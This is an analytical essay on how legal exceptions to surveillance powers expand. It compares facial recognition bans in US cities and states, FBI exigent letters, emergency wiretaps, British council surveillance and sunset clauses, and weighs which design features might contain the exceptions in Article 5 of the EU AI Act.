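New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, during a rise in murders, the city council allowed officers to request a face search when investigating listed violent crimes, but not to use the technology for general surveillance. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that officers had been receiving live alerts since early 2023 from a private camera network run by the non-profit Project NOLA. When a camera matched a face to the group's watchlist, an app sent the person's location to officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, a few of them for nonviolent offences. The police chief had paused the alerts in April 2025, and council members then proposed to legalise live use.

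The council's 2022 vote widened the text of the exception. The alerts fell outside that text, so strictly they breached the exception rather than widened it. If the council had legalised them afterwards, the exception would have widened in the order Gross reported for Ireland, where the police stretched a power first and the legislature later changed the law to match.

Virginia's ban was the shortest, lasting one year for searches of recorded images. From July 2021, local police could not use facial recognition unless the state legislature authorised it. In 2022 the legislature authorised it for a list of purposes that included identifying anyone whom police reasonably suspect of a crime, however minor. It also required the software to be highly accurate in federal tests and kept the ban on tracking people in public in real time.

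Vermont barred police from using facial recognition in October 2020 until the legislature decided otherwise, with a narrow exception for drones. In 2021 it added an exception for investigating child sexual exploitation, which lets police search only images they have already obtained lawfully. Few people would object to that purpose, and lawmakers did not go on to add others in the next four years.

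Maine and Boston had not loosened their limits on facial recognition by the end of 2025. Maine's 2021 law bars police from running facial recognition themselves. They may ask the FBI or the state's vehicle licensing office for a search when they have probable cause to connect an unidentified person to a serious crime, or to identify someone who is dead or missing. Boston's June 2020 ban stops city officials from using the technology or asking others to use it for them, though police may follow up a lead that another agency produced without being asked.

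### A short record, sorted by kind

| Place | Kind of change | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | none so far | list and threshold unchanged since February 2025 |
| Sweden | new exception | close to the EU ceiling, five months old |
| Hungary | text, and disputed interpretation | all petty offences since April 2025; police did not ban Pride in 2026 |
| Germany | text, partly blocked | internet face searches for asylum authorities, refused to federal police |
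| Britain | use | more deployments, fixed cameras, checks on registered offenders |
| New Orleans | text, then use outside the text | violent crimes from 2022; live alerts from 2023 |
| Virginia | text | ban replaced after one year; live tracking still illegal |
| Vermont | text | one added purpose in 2021 |
| Maine and Boston | none | unchanged to the end of 2025 |

Changes to the text of the laws fall into two groups. New Orleans, Virginia and Vermont started from a total or near-total ban and added purposes that most people consider serious, although Virginia's list covers any crime. Hungary started from a fairly broad power and extended it to conduct that carries only a fine. Hungary's change fits the prediction that exceptions expand to cover less serious matters, but its government wanted to stop a particular march, so it is a poor guide to what most parliaments will do.

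By the end of 2025, the five American laws had been in force for a combined 24 years or so, and lawmakers had widened them three times, or about once per eight years in force. All three changes came within two years of the original ban. One explanation is that lawmakers correct a total ban early and then leave it alone. But these laws are well known partly because they changed, so the rate across all American restrictions is probably lower.

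Europe's record is much shorter. The exceptions in Article 5 have applied for 22 months, and most countries that want to use them have had a law for less time or have none. How police use an exception is harder to judge than its text. In New Orleans, the live alerts ran for about two years before a newspaper described them to the public, although an ordinance required police to report their searches.

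## Which design features have contained exceptions

The ideal test of whether a design feature keeps an exception narrow would compare two powers that differ only in that feature. No two real laws match that closely, but the United States and Britain have several similar powers, and both countries have published figures on some of them for years.

### Emergency wiretaps

American investigators can start listening to someone's calls before a judge approves, under an urgent procedure much like the one in Article 5. The Justice Department's *Electronic Surveillance*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, lists three kinds of emergency, which are an immediate danger of death or serious injury, a conspiracy that threatens national security, and a conspiracy typical of organised crime. Read literally, the third would cover many drug investigations, but the manual tells prosecutors that only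 an imminent threat to life, such as a kidnapping, is likely to qualify. Officials have therefore interpreted their own exception more narrowly than it is written.

Officials have reason to be careful with emergency wiretaps. In *United States v. Crouch* (1987), a court threw out the evidence from one because nobody had faced an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

The procedure is also demanding. The investigators' request goes through specialist lawyers to a senior official in the department's Criminal Division, and then to one of the department's three most senior officials. The government then has 48 hours to obtain a court order. If it fails, everything it recorded is illegal. The application may rely only on facts the approving official knew when giving approval, so investigators can't use what they overheard to justify having listened. According to the manual, a fast review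 of an ordinary application is often better.

Emergency wiretaps are probably rare, but the evidence is indirect. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts gives no separate figure for them in the summary of its report for 2025. Federal judges authorised 873 wiretaps of all kinds that year, so emergency wiretaps can only be part of that total.

### Exigent letters

In the same years, the FBI ran another urgent procedure without a judge, a deadline or a senior signature. A senior FBI official could already get phone records (the numbers a person called, when, and for how long) quickly by signing a "national security letter" certifying that they were relevant to a national security investigation. A phone company could also hand over records voluntarily if it reasonably believed that somebody was in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

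After the attacks of September 2001, agents in New York began using a third method, "exigent letters" that asked phone companies for records at once and promised that a subpoena would follow. The practice then moved to a unit at FBI headquarters. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told a House committee that the unit had sent at least 722 such letters between March 2003 and November 2006, seeking records on more than 2,000 phone numbers. Many of the letters concerned no emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested the promised subpoena.

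The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) describes how this happened. The unit sent 70 letters in 2003 and 323 in 2004. For much of the period, it had no written guidance on when to use them. Staff did not have to get a supervisor's approval or keep copies. The unit's first chief told investigators that "exigent" meant a fast-moving matter that needed immediate attention, even if no one's life was at risk. Agents who joined later assumed that lawyers had approved the wording.

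Three phone companies had placed employees in the unit's office, and one of them set up a desktop icon that produced letters for agents to sign. Agents sometimes signed the letters after receiving the records. An employee of another company, on his second day there, refused to honour a letter without the proper legal papers, which "stunned" the FBI analyst who had brought it. His supervisor at the company told him to comply and collect the papers later.

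Agents soon skipped the letters in many cases and asked for records on at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by phone, in person or on post-it notes. One senior official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 and let them continue. After the inspector general's first report in March 2007, the FBI stopped using the letters, moved the phone companies' staff out of its offices, and eventually deleted records relating to nearly 20 percent of the numbers involved.

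The people who sent exigent letters mostly kept to the original purpose and did not move from terrorism to petty crime, but they dropped the safeguards. When the FBI reviewed 4,379 phone numbers, it linked nearly all of them to national security investigations and only 266, or 6 percent, to criminal or domestic terrorism cases. Exceptions included a letter seeking the phone records of reporters at *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* during a leak inquiry. Tracking only the types of offence investigated would have missed most of the misuse.

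Emergency wiretaps and exigent letters differ in too many ways to credit any one feature with containing the wiretap exception. Emergency wiretaps require a top official's permission, a judge's order within two days and a written record, and illegal recordings can't be used as evidence. Exigent letters had none of these constraints. Listening to calls also takes more work than handling phone records, which arrive as computer files, so agents had more reason to request records in bulk.

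### Emergencies without a judge

Phone companies still give records to the police in emergencies without a court order. An officer certifies in writing that somebody faces death or serious injury, and the company decides whether to release the data. Verizon received 34,544 such requests from law enforcement in the first half of 2025, compared with 314 wiretap orders, according to its *United States Transparency Report* (2025). Police made the emergency requests during kidnappings, bomb threats and hostage situations, but also in searches for fugitives and for missing children or elderly people.

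Use of this loose procedure has been surprisingly stable. Verizon received 34,976 emergency requests in the first half of 2021 and slightly fewer four years later, while warrants nearly doubled from 15,139 to 29,721. Emergencies fell from 29 to 22 percent of all police demands. Requiring a written statement about danger to life, checked by a company outside the police, may be enough to stop an urgent procedure from becoming the usual one. Over a longer period the number did grow. *The Law Enforcement Surveillance Reporting Gap* (Soghoian, 2011) reports that Verizon received about 25,000 emergency requests in 2006, roughly a third of the current annual rate. Verizon also gained many customers in those years, so the growth per customer was smaller.

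British figures show a similar pattern for a procedure that does involve a judge. Ministers can issue an urgent warrant to intercept communications, but a senior judge must confirm it within three working days. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees British surveillance powers, reported that 6 percent of interception applications were urgent in 2018 and around 3 percent in 2019. These figures cover only two years, and some of the urgent requests in 2018 may have come from officials who were still learning the new system.

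### Judges with and without a test to apply

Laws also differ in what they require a judge to check. To approve a wiretap, an American judge must find probable cause and be satisfied that ordinary methods would not work. To approve a pen register, which records the numbers a phone dials, the judge mostly has to confirm that a prosecutor has certified that the numbers are relevant to an investigation. An appeals court has called this role "ministerial".

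According to Soghoian, federal wiretap orders rose 2.8-fold, from 237 in 1987 to 663 in 2009. Over the same period, pen registers obtained by Justice Department agencies rose 7.4-fold, from 1,682 to 12,444. The difference fits the idea that a judge's approval restrains the police only if the judge has something to assess. But cost could also explain it, since someone has to listen to a wiretap.

Refusals can't explain the difference, because judges almost never refuse. American judges turned down 13 wiretap applications from 1999 to 2018 and approved about 49,000, according to the annual figures in EPIC's *Title III Wiretap Orders*. The Justice Department reports that in 2025 the secret foreign intelligence court approved all 250 applications for electronic surveillance, though it modified eight. Former federal prosecutors told Soghoian that the real screening of wiretap applications happened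 in a Justice Department office, which sent back weak drafts, often several times, before any judge saw them. If so, the strict test works mainly by making prosecutors prepare for it, and it would work less well where nobody reviews police requests internally.

Granick (2019), in *Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'*, argues that even the strict approval required for wiretaps can fail to protect privacy when new surveillance techniques appear, and that some techniques may be too dangerous to allow under any rules.

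Wiretaps and pen registers also differ in who counts them. Courts report wiretaps to their own administrative office, which must publish the figures by 30 June each year. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) came out on that date. The Justice Department counts its own pen registers. Soghoian found that it sent Congress the reports for 1999 to 2003 in one batch and those for 2004 to 2008 in a second batch in 2009. The department also reported fewer than 20 emergency disclosures a year, although Verizon alone had received 25,000 requests in 2006. The law required the department to report only disclosures of message content to its own agencies, which left out nearly all emergency disclosures.

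### British councils before and after 2012

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 let British local councils covertly follow and film people to prevent crime or disorder if a senior council official approved. Newspapers found councils using it against dog fouling and littering. In 2008 the council in Poole watched a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful.

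The coalition government that took office in 2010 had promised to restrict the power. *Regulation of surveillance*, the official notes to the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, sets out two changes that a government review proposed. Councils would need a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance, the use of informants and access to communications data. They could use covert surveillance only against offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or against the sale of alcohol and tobacco to children. The threshold excluded dog fouling and littering, which carry only fines, but kept fly-tipping, which carries up to five years in prison.

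Councils' use of covert surveillance fell sharply. The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted about 8,500 council operations in the two years before the spring of 2010, or some 4,300 a year. IPCO reported 233 council authorisations of covert surveillance between April and December 2017, which it annualised to 310. That is 93 percent lower, though Big Brother Watch's count may include some other kinds of operation.

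The new rules don't explain all of the fall in councils' use of covert surveillance. Police and other law enforcement agencies did not need a magistrate's approval or face a new threshold, yet their use fell by 70 percent over ten years, from about 20,000 authorisations a year to 5,989. If council use had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 1,300 council authorisations in 2017. On this rough estimate, something specific to councils accounts for a further drop of about 1,000. That could be the magistrates, the threshold, embarrassment over the newspaper stories or the deep cuts to council budgets after 2010.

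Use has stayed low. Councils authorised covert surveillance about 310 times in 2018 and 327 times in 2019, long after newspapers had stopped covering the scandal. This counts against the ratchet, and it suggests that the rules helped keep use low, because embarrassment usually fades. It is harder to say which rule mattered more, since both took effect in November 2012. The threshold applied only to covert surveillance, while the magistrate's approval applied to all three techniques, so comparing the three before and after 2012 might separate the rules' effects.

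The two limits are also not equally protected. Parliament wrote the requirement for a magistrate's approval into the act itself, but ministers introduced the threshold through an order under the 2000 act. A later government could lower the threshold with another order, which would get much less attention than a bill.

### Renewal by notice and renewal by vote

In the United States, some emergency powers expire unless Congress votes to keep them. Others, such as national emergency powers, continue unless Congress votes to end them. A president who declares a national emergency gains special powers under many statutes, for example to impose sanctions or redirect military construction money.

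Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after a Senate committee found that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since 1933. Each emergency now ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which needs no vote. Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution of both houses. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled against laws that let Congress overrule the executive without the president's signature. Congress then changed the procedure so that a resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to override a veto.

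By the end of 2025, presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, and roughly half were still in force. The oldest dates from the hostage crisis with Iran in November 1979. Presidents themselves ended almost all the others, including the emergencies behind sanctions on South Africa (ended in 1991) and Libya (ended in 2004). Congress had ended only one by law, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023, after President Joe Biden had already announced that it would end the following month.

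Two sets of votes show that a power that expires unless Congress renews it is easier to end than one that continues until Congress stops it. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds, and the emergency lasted until Biden ended it in January 2021. The Patriot Act's surveillance provisions, by contrast, stayed expired in 2020 although 80 senators voted to restore them.

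The comparison exaggerates the effect of the voting rule, since most national emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, which few American voters oppose. Some of these emergencies might easily survive an annual vote, but others might lapse by accident, and a president could then lose sanctions that nearly everyone supports. Congress has avoided this problem with expiry dates in other laws by passing short extensions.

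A strict rule on emergencies can also lead governments to use a different law. South Africa's government would have needed 60 percent votes to prolong a state of emergency, and it never declared one for Covid-19. It instead used a disaster management statute that let a minister extend the restrictions one month at a time, and the extensions continued until April 2022.

### The features side by side

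In the table below, "good" means that several cases with figures suggest the feature contains exceptions. "Thin" means that there are only one or two cases, or that there is a strong rival explanation. "Absent" means that nobody has really tried the feature.

| Feature | What the record shows | Evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Legislatures lengthen lists, but in public votes; the list for US wiretaps grew while their use fell | thin | cost of wiretaps, encryption |
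| Penalty threshold | British councils lost the power for offences that carry only fines | thin | magistrates' approval began at the same time |
| Prior authorisation | Council use fell by about 93 percent; wiretaps grew more slowly than pen registers | good | scandal, budget cuts, cost of listening |
| Urgent procedure with a deadline | Urgent interceptions in Britain were 6 percent, then 3 percent; exigent letters, which had no deadline, spread quickly | thin | senior approval, easier access to records |
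| Sunset needing a vote | Six of 39 decisions ended a power and eight only narrowed one; Congress has rarely ended a national emergency | good | who held the majority; the kind of power |
| Published counts | US delayed-notice searches rose by 64 percent between 2013 and 2022 despite annual reports | thin | none needed, since the numbers rose anyway |
| Independent evaluation | An inspector general ended exigent letters, but legislatures in Australia, Germany and France still widened or extended powers | thin | the letters were illegal and the press reported them |
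| Higher legal ceiling | Sweden's law mostly stays under the EU limit; nobody has tested Hungary's extension in court | thin | the laws are very new |
| Deletion or exclusion of data | A US court rejected emergency wiretap evidence in 1987; the FBI deleted some phone records years late | thin | officials may also fear discipline |
| Rising majorities | South Africa used another law | absent | |

Only two features, prior authorisation and sunset clauses, are rated "good", both with reservations. The evidence for prior authorisation shows more about how often officials use a power than about whether they use it for lesser crimes. A sunset clause works only where a power's opponents have enough votes.

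Published counts do a poor job of containing exceptions on their own, but other features depend on them. Nobody could have compared British councils before and after 2012 without figures, and exigent letters lasted partly because the unit sending them did not know how many it had sent. Counts seem to help when an outside body can act on them, as the inspector general did.

### Article 5 against the table

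Article 5 of the AI Act has more of these features than any other power in this comparison. It has a closed list, a penalty threshold, prior independent authorisation, and an urgent procedure with a deadline and a deletion rule. It also ranks above national laws and limits what they can permit.

The judge's test under Article 5 is closer to the test for wiretaps than to the test for pen registers, because the judge has to assess whether the use is necessary and proportionate. But a wiretap order covers a few phones, while a single authorisation to scan a railway station for a weekend could cover tens of thousands of passers-by. The number of people scanned could therefore grow quickly while the number of authorisations stays low. Section 702 is the extreme case, with one court certification a year and about 350,000 targets. The annual reports under the AI Act would show this kind of growth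 only if they gave the number of faces scanned, as the Metropolitan Police does for its trials.

The urgent procedure has a 24-hour deadline, compared with 48 hours for the American one. However, the Act does not require a senior officer to approve an urgent deployment, and who decides is left to national law or the police. The procedure also lacks the outside check that phone companies provide. Verizon rejected about 13 percent of the warrants and court orders it received in the first half of 2025, often for mundane reasons such as a wrong number. Police who run their own cameras need nobody else's cooperation, so they face about as little outside checking as FBI agents did when phone company staff worked alongside them.

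If a police force scanned a crowd without asking for approval, a judge would have no way of knowing. The duty to notify two regulators after each use also depends on the force reporting itself. A national law could require the software to log every use automatically and send the log to a regulator. Exigent letters might have ended much sooner if the phone companies' computers had sent the inspector general a monthly count of them.

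Article 5 is weaker on evaluation. The police write the impact assessment themselves before they use a system, and the Commission's annual review covers the list of bans. Neither has to include a later check of whether the scans caught anyone or how many people officers stopped by mistake. France's temporary camera trial had an independent committee to examine such questions, though parliament extended the trial despite its mixed results.

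The most obvious gap is that the exceptions have no sunset clause. To remove an exception, the Commission would have to propose it, and the Parliament and the Council would both have to agree. With an expiry date, the exceptions would end unless the Parliament and the Council both agreed to keep them. The Parliament had wanted a ban without exceptions, so an expiry date would have given it a strong position at the first renewal, if its later members held the same view.

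A member state can still put an expiry date in its own law, since the Act allows stricter national rules. Where one party or a stable coalition controls parliament, parliament would probably keep renewing the law, and limiting the exception would depend mainly on prior authorisation by a judge.
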